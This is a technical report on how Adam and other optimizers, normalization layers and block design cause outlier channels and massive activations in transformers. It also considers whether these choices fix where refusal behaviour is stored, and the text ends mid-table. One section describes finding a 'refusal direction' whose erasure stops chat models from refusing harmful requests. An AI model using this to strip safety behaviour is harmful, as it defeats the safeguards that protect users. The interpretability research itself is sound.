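# How optimizers and architecture affect where language models store safety behaviour

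## What are channels, directions and outliers in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Almost all are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. In a trained model, a few positions in the list hold numbers tens or even thousands of times larger than the rest. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, certain patterns across the whole list control behaviours such as refusal.

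Researchers know a good deal about what causes the large numbers, which depend on choices that developers make before training starts: the optimizer, which is the rule for turning errors into changes to the model's weights; the normalization, which rescales each list of numbers before a layer uses it; and the design of attention, which moves information between tokens. This report is about whether those choices also determine where a model stores safety behaviour, a question that far fewer studies address.

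### The residual stream and attention

The Llama family of open models, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, take as their reference design, shows the usual arrangement. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers; in Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, alternately attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, two to a layer. Each block computes an update and adds it:

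new vector = old vector + block(normalized old vector)

The residual stream is a running sum, with one vector per token, that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

An attention block has several parallel heads. In each head, three matrices turn a token's normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. An output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. During text generation, the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. Keys and values have their own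 coordinates, 128 per head in Llama 2 7B, so coordinate 54 of a key does not correspond to coordinate 54 of the residual stream.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It maps the token's vector to a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and maps the result back to the vector's original size.

### Why no channel should be special

A channel is one coordinate of a token's vector. A direction is a weighted combination of channels. The position of a token's vector along a direction is the sum of the vector's coordinates, each multiplied by the direction's weight for that channel. Channel 7 is also a direction, with weight one on coordinate 7 and zero everywhere else.

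The mathematics of the residual stream does not favour that kind of direction over any other, because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix, and a matrix can absorb a change of coordinates (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*).

Rotating the coordinates can remove an outlier channel without changing the function the model computes, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the stream has two channels and holds the vector (10, 0), and the next layer reads it with the weights (2, 1). The layer receives 2 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 20. Rotating both the vector and the weights by about 53 degrees turns them into (6, 8) and (0.4, 2.2), and the layer still receives 0.4 × 6 + 2.2 × 8 = 20. The vector's length also stays at 10, so the two results would still match if a normalization step first divided the vector by its length. Channel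 1 looks like an extreme outlier before the rotation, but neither channel stands out afterwards.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for a whole transformer. Pick any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Apply Q to the embedding table and to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and apply the inverse of Q at the input of every matrix that reads from it. The proof follows the vector through the network:

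- The stream starts out as the old vector times Q.
- RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama, divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its entries. Rotation leaves that size alone, so the normalized vector is also the old one times Q.
- The first matrix of each block cancels Q before any nonlinear function acts.
- The block's output matrix restores Q, so update and stream add up correctly in the new coordinates.
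- The last matrix cancels Q once more, and the predictions come out unchanged.

Real models need some preparation before the theorem applies. LayerNorm, an older normalization, also subtracts the vector's mean, which singles out the direction in which all channels have equal weight (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Both normalizations also usually have a learned scale for each channel. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the mean subtraction and the scales into the neighbouring matrices, which does not change the output. Elhage and colleagues tested the symmetry numerically on a model whose normalization is unaffected by rotation. Randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss far less than training with a new random seed does. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to remove outliers, by rotating a trained model before quantization, which means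 storing numbers with fewer bits.

The squared weights of a direction of length one sum to one, so across d channels they average 1/d. If no channel is special, a typical weight is therefore about 1/√d. With 4,096 channels that is 1/64, and a feature of strength 10 would add only about 0.16 to each channel. A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose axes depart from this pattern in a way that random directions do not.

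Other parts of the model can be rotated less freely. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) work out which rotations each part allows. The value vectors of a head can rotate freely, because attention only averages them. In models with rotary position embedding, which encodes a token's position by turning pairs of key and query channels through an angle, keys can rotate only within each pair. The weights cannot absorb a general rotation of the feed-forward hidden units, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. A special role for one residual channel therefore needs an explanation, while a special role for one hidden unit would not be surprising.

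The architecture alone cannot determine which residual channels become large. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that if rewriting the parameters changes a quantity while the model's function stays the same, the quantity is a property of the parameters and gives no information about the function. By that standard, which channels are large depends on the particular parameters that training produced. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was the optimizer Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately.

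### Outlier channels, massive activations and attention sinks

The large values came to wide attention as a problem for running big models on 8-bit numbers, which was the goal of *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). A simple 8-bit scheme stretches one grid of 255 steps over all the values in a matrix, so a single huge value makes the steps coarse and small values round to zero. *LLM.int8()* reported channels with magnitudes up to 20 times those of other channels, which appeared in every layer of models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. It counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels.

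Setting these channels to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues chose the threshold of 6 only because storing everything above it in 16 bits stopped the loss of accuracy. The number of outlier channels depends heavily on the criterion. Elhage and colleagues kept the threshold of 6 but did not require outliers to persist across layers, and they found 20 to 60 outlier channels, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with only 200 million parameters.

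An outlier channel is a channel whose activations are much larger than those of the typical channel in the same layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower term, "massive activation", as a single value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In Llama 2 7B, such values occur in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive.

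In the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, massive activations occur in different channels from Dettmers's outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a slightly adapted version of the 2022 criterion to these models and found 10 and 25 outlier channels respectively, none of which carried massive activations. The criterion requires a channel to have large values at 6% or more of positions, so a channel that is enormous at two tokens and ordinary at all others doesn't qualify.

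Papers use these terms inconsistently. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, tabulate the names that different papers use, and their table shows that An and colleagues call both phenomena "outliers". Numerical cut-offs also don't transfer well between models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, and they pick out the largest channel relative to the median instead of applying a fixed threshold.

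An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the common explanation that softmax weights must sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must go somewhere, and it tends to go to a token such as the first. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

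A sink is a token, an outlier channel is a coordinate, and a massive activation is the value of one coordinate at one token. Sinks and massive activations often involve the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either without the other.

### Two measures called kurtosis

Any threshold for what counts as an outlier is arbitrary, so most work on the causes of outliers instead reports kurtosis, which measures how much a few channels dominate. Papers define kurtosis in two ways, and values computed under different definitions are not comparable.

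Elhage and colleagues treated the d entries of a token's vector as a sample from a distribution. They computed the sample's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, and averaged it over many tokens. If features point in random directions, the entries follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. In trained models, the average was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, which confirms that the heavy tails belong to the coordinate axes. A kurtosis above 3 shows a privileged basis, but a value of 3 does not rule one out, because features that are aligned with the axes and follow a bell curve would also give 3.

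He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first summarize each channel by its root-mean-square value s over all tokens, and then compute

kurtosis = average of s⁴ ÷ (average of s²)²

where both averages run over the d channels. The result is 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches d when one channel dominates. With four channels of sizes 10, 1, 1 and 1 it is 3.8, close to the maximum of 4. A reading of 3 is therefore unremarkable on the first scale and a sign of clear imbalance on the second.

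The second measure also fails to distinguish outlier channels from massive activations, because either can produce high kurtosis. For example, a channel that holds 2,600 at one token out of 4,096 and about 0.2 at the others has a root-mean-square value of roughly 41. That is some 200 times the value for an ordinary channel, although this channel is ordinary at every token but one. He and colleagues also report the ratio of the largest to the median entry of a token's vector, averaged over tokens, and find that it is highly correlated with the kurtosis.

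### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and each token position after the end of the instruction, they subtracted the average residual stream over the harmless prompts from the average over the harmful ones, which gave one candidate vector. They then tested the candidates on further prompts and kept the one that best stopped the model from refusing harmful requests when erased and made it refuse harmless ones when added, with as little other change as possible. This vector is the refusal direction. In each of 13 open models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction had both effects.

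Yao and colleagues observe that the two tests use the vector differently. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length and sign. Erasing it removes whatever part of the stream lies along the line through the vector, so its length and sign don't affect the result.

The refusal direction is a difference of averages, so it rotates with the residual stream when someone rotates the model. Its relation to the activations stays the same, but its weights on individual channels change. How much of refusal lies on channel 1415, for example, therefore depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. The baseline for that weight is 1/√d, but the actual spread of refusal across channels has to be measured.

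### Four senses of "where"

Papers that locate a behaviour inside a model may place it in a layer, a component (an attention head or a feed-forward block), a set of weights, or a channel. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B can be located precisely in all four ways. They arise in the feed-forward block of layer 2, through unusually large entries in the matrix that maps the block's hidden units back to the residual stream, and they occupy channels 1415 and 2533. Refusal, by contrast, could depend on a handful of layers and still be spread evenly over all 4,096 channels.

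Rotating the residual stream changes its channels and the individual entries of every matrix connected to it, but leaves layers and components the same. Evidence that safety behaviour depends on certain heads or layers therefore does not show whether it also depends on particular channels. McClendon and colleagues trace each channel to its "writer rows", the rows of the blocks' output matrices that feed it. An optimizer that treats each parameter separately can favour a channel through those rows.

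Outliers are the better understood half of the subject, but predicting that they will exist is different from predicting which channels they will occupy. A training recipe that reliably raises kurtosis reliably produces outliers, but neither kurtosis measure can be used to locate them, because shuffling the channels leaves both values unchanged. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a small open research model, with different random seeds. The three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within a run, the positions settle by about step 4,000 of 143,000. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the channel that triggers massive activations has a fixed position within any one trained model.

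Channel numbers are therefore of little use for comparing runs. A relation can carry over between runs, for instance that the refusal direction puts more than its 1/√d share on whichever channels became outliers. A training recipe could produce that relation in every run even if the outlier channels had different numbers each time. It could also guarantee outliers without giving the refusal direction a larger share on them.

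## Why do Adam-trained models put very large activations on single channels?

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's step using statistics it keeps for that parameter alone. Its steps therefore depend on the coordinates used for the weights, even though the function the model computes does not. Researchers have tested whether this causes the large activations by replacing Adam or rotating the coordinates it works in. In several models, kurtosis fell from over 100 to about 3, the value expected when no channel has a special role. In other models the same changes had little effect, so Adam is probably a large part of the cause but not all of it.

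### What Adam does to a rotated gradient

The gradient g has one entry per parameter: the rate at which the model's loss, or prediction error, changes with that parameter. Gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient from a random batch of text. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

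v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

step = −η × m ÷ (√v + ε)

Adam does the squaring, square root and division separately for each entry. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, and ε is a tiny number, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. On the first step, this gives m = g and v = g², so every parameter moves by almost exactly η, however large or small its gradient is.

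Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (7, 1) and the learning rate η is 0.1. A second copy of the model computes the same function in coordinates rotated by about 37 degrees, where the gradient is (5, 5). Gradient descent takes the step (−0.7, −0.1) in the original coordinates and (−0.5, −0.5) in the rotated ones. Rotating the second step back gives (−0.7, −0.1), so the two copies still match. Adam's first step is (−0.1, −0.1) in both coordinate systems. Rotating the second one back gives (−0.14, −0.02), which is a different step, so the two copies no longer compute the same function.

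The squaring causes the mismatch. Rotating the gradient and then squaring each entry gives (25, 25), whereas squaring first gives (49, 1), which the rotation turns into (38.6, 30.2).

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if applying the same rotation to the starting parameters and the loss function also rotates every later point of the training run in the same way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD has this property. The gradient of the rotated loss is the rotated gradient, and multiplying by the learning rate preserves this. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, also preserves it, because a sum of rotated vectors is the rotated sum. Adam has the property only for the few rotations that reorder the axes or flip their signs. It can therefore treat axes differently from other directions, but it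 has no built-in preference for one axis over another.

Adam benefits from working in the usual coordinates, where each axis is one parameter. Maes and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by rotating each gradient, computing Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotating the step back. Applying one random rotation across all parameters slowed training by 16%. The entries of v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, became more alike, so the step sizes varied less between parameters. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same output neuron did not slow training.

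### The rotation experiments

Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam by ruling out other explanations. In their 200-million-parameter model, they first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and per-channel scales depend on the coordinates. So they trained a version with a single scale for all channels and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were just as heavy-tailed or slightly more so.

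Their second suspect was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. The team had already found that rotating a trained model barely changes its loss, which rules out such a benefit when the model runs. Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also pass through the network. To check, they trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

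- In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the inverse when it writes. All layers work in one coordinate system, and the stream uses another.
- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no two layers work in the same coordinates.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, which is evidence against the floating-point explanation. If precision depended on particular axes, the independent rotations should have increased the loss.

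The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both the shared-rotation and independent-rotations models. In the coordinates in which the layers work, however, the shared-rotation model had tails about as heavy as the original's, while the independent-rotations model had only small tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers had followed the coordinates of the weights, and they needed many layers to share those coordinates, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the layers "colluding".

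An optimizer that handles each weight separately could produce very large activations on single channels. If it slightly favours one channel in every matrix that writes to that channel, the contributions add up in the residual stream. Rotating each matrix's output independently would spread them over many channels instead. Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the coordinates, but Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with a different optimizer. They attributed the activations to Adam only provisionally and left open the possibility of an unidentified mechanism.

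### Replacing Adam

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their optimizer and, for SGD, in the length of training. They measured the kurtosis of each token's activations, which is 3 for a normal distribution, and averaged it over the layers.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
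|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but keeps no running average of the gradient itself, and it still produced strong outliers. SGD without momentum gave a much worse model, so its low kurtosis could reflect poor training. That explanation does not apply to SGD with momentum, which reached a better perplexity than Adam, although it needed far more steps.

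SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, because it does not adapt step sizes to past gradients at all. Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to separate the two. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each of the model's parameter tensors. At every step it then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g in the ordinary coordinates.
2. Multiply it by Q.
3. Update Adam's two averages from Qg and compute Adam's step from them.
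4. Multiply the step by the inverse of Q and apply it to the parameters.

The model's architecture stays the same, and the optimizer still adapts its step sizes, but along random directions instead of the channels. In this setting, kurtosis fell from 140 to 3 with almost no increase in perplexity.

All five runs changed the standard GPT-2 architecture in two ways. They used a single normalization scale for all channels, and they replaced softmax with "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can give little attention to every token. Standard GPT-2 trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 291.7. OrthoAdam needed both changes to achieve low kurtosis. Its kurtosis was 323 with ordinary softmax and 381 with a separate normalization scale for each channel.

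Kaul and colleagues also trained models for longer with all four combinations of optimizer and softmax, and reported results for the first token separately. These models again had 130 million parameters and a single normalization scale.

| Training | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
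| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, changing the optimizer mainly affected the ordinary tokens, where outlier channels appear, while changing the softmax mainly affected the first token, where massive activations appear. In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam alone changed nothing. OrthoAdam has no preference for particular channels, so Adam's dependence on the axes cannot explain the outliers in that run. Combining OrthoAdam with the softmax change worked in every model. At 1.4 billion parameters, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at the other tokens, without worsening perplexity.

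He and colleagues tested the same idea with rotations computed from the gradients instead of drawn at random. Shampoo is an optimizer that rescales a whole gradient matrix at once, using two matrices built from past gradients. This amounts to rotating the parameters into the eigenvectors of those matrices, applying AdaFactor (a relative of Adam that needs less memory), and rotating back. SOAP does the same with AdamW, the usual version of Adam. He and colleagues could therefore test AdaFactor and AdamW with and without the rotation. In 130-million-parameter models trained on code, the rotation greatly reduced outliers for both.

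The rotations also made training slightly faster per step. Maes and colleagues found that random rotations slowed training, but that rotating Adam's coordinates to match the main directions of each gradient matrix gave a similar speed-up. Good training evidently doesn't require Adam's usual axes, so a developer could avoid most outliers without accepting a worse model.

Kurtosis reflects only the largest activations, whatever they encode. Adam's updates depend on the axes for every weight it trains, including those that produce refusal, so in principle Adam could also align a refusal direction with particular channels. These experiments did not measure that direction, which could be too small a part of the residual stream to affect kurtosis.

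### Which optimizers depend on the coordinates

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a general test for optimizers. It starts with a model that uses two matrices, U and V, only through their product W = UVᵀ. Multiplying both by the same rotation Q leaves the product unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. The residual stream has a similar symmetry, since one matrix writes to it and another reads from it. An optimizer passes the test if a run that starts from UQ and VQ stays an exact rotated copy of the run that starts from U and V. W is then the same in both runs at every step.

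For optimizers that use only the current gradient matrix G, Singh shows that the passing rules are exactly those of the form

step = H(GGᵀ) × G

where H can be any matrix computed from GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between rows of G, and rotating all the rows together does not change them. H therefore cannot detect the rotation, and the remaining factor G rotates as it should. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to every entry of the gradient always fails.

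Singh sorts nine optimizers in this way, including several that keep a memory of past gradients:

- **Rotation-equivariant:** gradient descent, scalar-Adam, Muon and Shampoo.
- **Coordinate-wise:** Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor.

Scalar-Adam replaces Adam's separate divisors with a single one, based on the mean squared gradient over all parameters. In the two-parameter example, that mean is 25 in both coordinate systems, so the divisor is 5 in both. The step is (−0.14, −0.02) in the original coordinates, and the rotated copy takes the same step, rotated. Muon, which several developers now use in place of Adam, splits the momentum matrix into independent components and gives them all equal strength. Rotating the matrix changes the directions of the components but not their strengths, so Muon's step rotates too. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* (2026)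 contains a separate proof that SGD, Muon and Shampoo have this property.

Singh then tested the practical effect of this difference, mainly on matrix sensing, where an optimizer must reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from a limited number of random measurements. The hidden matrix has rank 3, so it combines only three independent patterns. Infinitely many other matrices fit the measurements equally well, so the result depends on which one the optimizer reaches. With the best learning rate for each method, every run of an equivariant optimizer had a lower relative error (at most 0.313) than every run of a coordinate-wise one (at least 0.337).

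The split between optimizers was less clear outside this setup. On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, while signum recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

To find out which part of Adam was responsible, Singh built Adam-p, whose divisor blends the two versions:

divisor = (Adam's own divisor)ᵖ × (the shared divisor)¹⁻ᵖ

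This is Adam at p = 1 and essentially scalar-Adam at p = 0. With p = 0.5, the first step of the two-parameter example would be about (−0.12, −0.04), between Adam's (−0.1, −0.1) and scalar-Adam's (−0.14, −0.02). The error fell from 0.576 to 0.201 as p went from 1 to 0 at a fixed learning rate.

Lowering p in Adam-p makes the step sizes more equal and also weakens the dependence on the axes. Singh separated these effects with a version of Adam that uses one divisor per row of each matrix. This version passes the rotation test but still gives different rows different step sizes. It closed only about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam. So in matrix sensing, most of Adam's disadvantage came from unequal step sizes, and a smaller part came from its dependence on the axes.

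Singh measured reconstruction error and rank, but not outlier channels. The theory identifies which optimizers can treat channels differently from other directions, but it doesn't show that those optimizers will put very large activations on single channels. The evidence for that comes from the language-model experiments.

Adam's dependence on the choice of basis extends to attention in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Singh made two copies of the model that computed the same function, but the query and key matrices in one were rotated versions of those in the other. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the copies remained equivalent up to rounding error.

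### Learning rate, epsilon and weight decay

He and colleagues also varied Adam's settings in a language model with 125 million parameters. The table shows two of the three designs they compared, a standard one and one with gated attention, which lets a head reduce its own output. The third design, not shown, leaves out the usual normalization layers. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the SOAP runs went back to the smaller ε. Kurtosis here is computed from each channel's root-mean-square value and has a minimum of 1.

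| Training setup | Standard design | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW with default settings | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 16.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, limited outliers in both designs. SOAP was by far the best choice in the standard design but no better than a larger ε in the gated one.

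The effect of the learning rate is the most consistent of these results. In other runs, He and colleagues lowered it from 0.001 to 0.0003 and got fewer outliers without slower convergence. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and found that a higher learning rate increased the ratio of the largest to the median activation for all six, including Muon and Shampoo. Dependence on the axes therefore can't be the only way a high learning rate matters. He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis from one update into terms by their power of the learning rate, η. They found that the terms beyond the first power, which grow faster than η itself, drive the increase.

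Raising ε makes Adam behave more like SGD with momentum. When √v is much smaller than ε, the divisor is about ε for every parameter, so the step is about −(η/ε) × m, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels* shows that if the gradients are a hundredth of ε, Adam's step is within about 1% of this one. This similarity to SGD could explain why a larger ε reduces outliers, although the paper concerns image models. He and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁵ in a model with 7 billion parameters, which cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training significantly slower.

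Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits how large an activation can become. McClendon and colleagues varied its strength λ in a model with 51 million parameters and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the weight decay roughly halved the peak. Typical activations shrink too, so a channel with a lower peak may dominate just as much. In one layer, the ratio of the largest to the median activation kept rising after the largest activation had begun to fall.

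Their measurements also show how Adam keeps large channels large. In Pythia-410m, weight decay pulled on the weights that write to these channels with a relative strength of 0.01, while the gradient pushed back with a strength of only about 0.0001. Under plain gradient descent, these weights would therefore have shrunk. After Adam's division, the gradient's push was stronger than the decay for the large channels and close to zero for randomly chosen ones.

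This happens because Adam responds more to a gradient's consistency than to its size. If a parameter's gradient is 0.001 at every step, then m and √v are both 0.001, and Adam takes a full step of η. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, m is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. A small gradient that keeps the same sign can therefore sustain a very large weight.

Outliers may also grow with the length of training. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) compared the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the one before, and found larger outliers in each successive model. The paper attributes the trend to longer training with AdamW, but the models also differ in data and computing power. Large outliers remained after SigLIP2 was fine-tuned with Muon. If language models behave the same way, changing the optimizer only for post-training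 would not remove them. However, the measurements come from the hidden units of feed-forward blocks, where the nonlinear function already gives each axis a special role.

### Conflicting results and open causes

Two studies disagree about Shampoo. He et al. found that Shampoo-style rotation strongly reduced outliers, but in Vlassis et al.'s experiments, Shampoo had the highest ratio of largest to median activation and Muon had the lowest. By Singh's test, neither optimizer depends on the axes, so if axis dependence were the only factor, the two should not end up at opposite extremes.

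Part of the conflict may come from where each group measured activations. Vlassis and colleagues measured the input to the model's final layer, while He and colleagues measured the residual stream throughout the network and found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur near the end. The groups also used different architectures, and He and colleagues used AdaFactor in Shampoo's coordinates instead of Shampoo itself. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

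The evidence that Muon prevents these large activations is also mixed. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a few entries dominate layer inputs much more in models trained with AdamW than in models trained with Muon. But in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), using Muon for all weights in 1.4-billion-parameter models reduced kurtosis only from 1,819 to 361. Bringing it near zero also required changes to the architecture.

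In the best-supported account, He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to the interaction between coordinate-wise optimizers and the standard placement of normalization before each block. This fits the runs in which one change alone had little effect but two together removed the outliers. It doesn't explain why so few channels become large. Adam's updates depend on the coordinate axes but treat them all alike, so they could just as well have produced hundreds of moderately large channels. McClendon and colleagues looked for what determines which channels stay large in Pythia-410m, but found that Adam had pushed the channels that later collapsed as strongly as the ones that survived.

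## How do normalization and block design change outlier channels?

Transformers trained with Adam develop outlier channels under every standard kind of normalization, including one with no trainable weights. But block design greatly affects how extreme the outliers become. In 7-billion-parameter models, He and colleagues measured a peak kurtosis of over 600 with the standard block and under 10 with a redesigned one, at the same loss.

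### What a normalization layer computes

A normalization layer takes one token's vector x, which has d channels, and computes a new value for each channel j:

LayerNorm: output j = γⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of x) ÷ (standard deviation of x) + bⱼ

RMSNorm: output j = γⱼ × xⱼ ÷ (root-mean-square of x)

The scales γ and shifts b are trainable, with one value per channel, and start at 1 and 0 respectively. Kovaleva and colleagues in 2021 and Wei and colleagues in 2022 attributed outliers to these parameters. This was plausible because the division uses the same number for every channel, while γ scales each channel separately, so training could enlarge one channel by raising its scale.

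Dividing by the root-mean-square also caps every channel of RMSNorm's output at √d before γ applies, because a vector's root-mean-square is at least its largest entry divided by √d. McLean, Prince and colleagues (2026) point this out in *MXNorm*, a paper on more efficient normalization. They found that activations often reach the cap, especially in early layers, which happens when one channel is much larger than all the others.

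### Outliers with every norm

He and colleagues tested this suspicion on 130-million-parameter models trained with AdamW. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Simple RMSNorm, which fixes every γ at 1, leaving only the division. All three produced outliers, and Simple RMSNorm had the highest kurtosis. Park and colleagues later mistakenly cited this work as evidence that Simple RMSNorm prevents outliers.

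The position of the norm made no decisive difference either. Most current models, including Llama, are "Pre-Norm": each block reads a normalized copy of the stream. The original transformer was "Post-Norm", which normalizes the stream itself after each update:

new vector = Norm(old vector + block(old vector))

Outliers appeared in both.

The details of a norm can still matter. McLean and colleagues estimated the root-mean-square from the largest value in each block of neighbouring channels, using either the plain average or the root-mean-square of those maxima. In a test model with 1,024 channels, the plain average allowed outputs of up to 133, compared with 32 for RMSNorm and 17 for the other estimate. When they trained models with 8 billion parameters, the plain-average version's loss spiked suddenly, and in the same step a single channel grew very large across all tokens. Its final loss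 was 2.175, against 2.132 for RMSNorm and 2.126 for the other estimate. McLean and colleagues suspect that large outputs cause large weight updates, which compound. The timing is consistent with this, but the instability could also have caused the outlier.

### The Outlier Protected block

Simply removing norms makes a transformer train badly, so He and colleagues had to replace the norms' benefits before they could find out what happens without them. Norms keep each block's update small relative to the stream, and they limit the size of queries and keys. If the dot products between queries and keys grow too large, softmax gives nearly all of its weight to one token and training can become unstable, a failure known as entropy collapse.

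The Outlier Protected block changes the standard Pre-Norm design as follows:

1. It removes the norms in front of the attention and feed-forward blocks.
2. It multiplies each block's output by a small number w before adding it to the stream, so that new vector = old vector + w × block(old vector). The theory suggests a w of about one over the square root of the number of layers.
3. It normalizes the queries and keys inside each attention head, which prevents entropy collapse.
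4. Optionally, it rescales the input of the feed-forward block so that the nonlinear function receives values of ordinary size.

Some normalization therefore remains, but it acts on the queries and keys and not on the residual stream.

The new block matched the standard one in quality. On a dataset of books, the two designs reached perplexities of 18.9 and 19.1 with 100 million parameters, 16.2 each with 320 million, and 13.9 each with 1.2 billion. With 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one layer of the standard model and at around 20 in the Outlier Protected model. In a longer run at the same size, on 90 billion tokens, the gap in kurtosis was still at least tenfold throughout training.

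He et al. also changed one design into the other step by step. The table gives the peak kurtosis at the input to the second layer of 130-million-parameter models, averaged over three seeds. Kurtosis here is the measure with a minimum of 1.

| Norms that read the stream | Scaled-down updates | Query-key norm | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (standard design) | no | no | 131.8 |
| All | yes | no | 46.4 |
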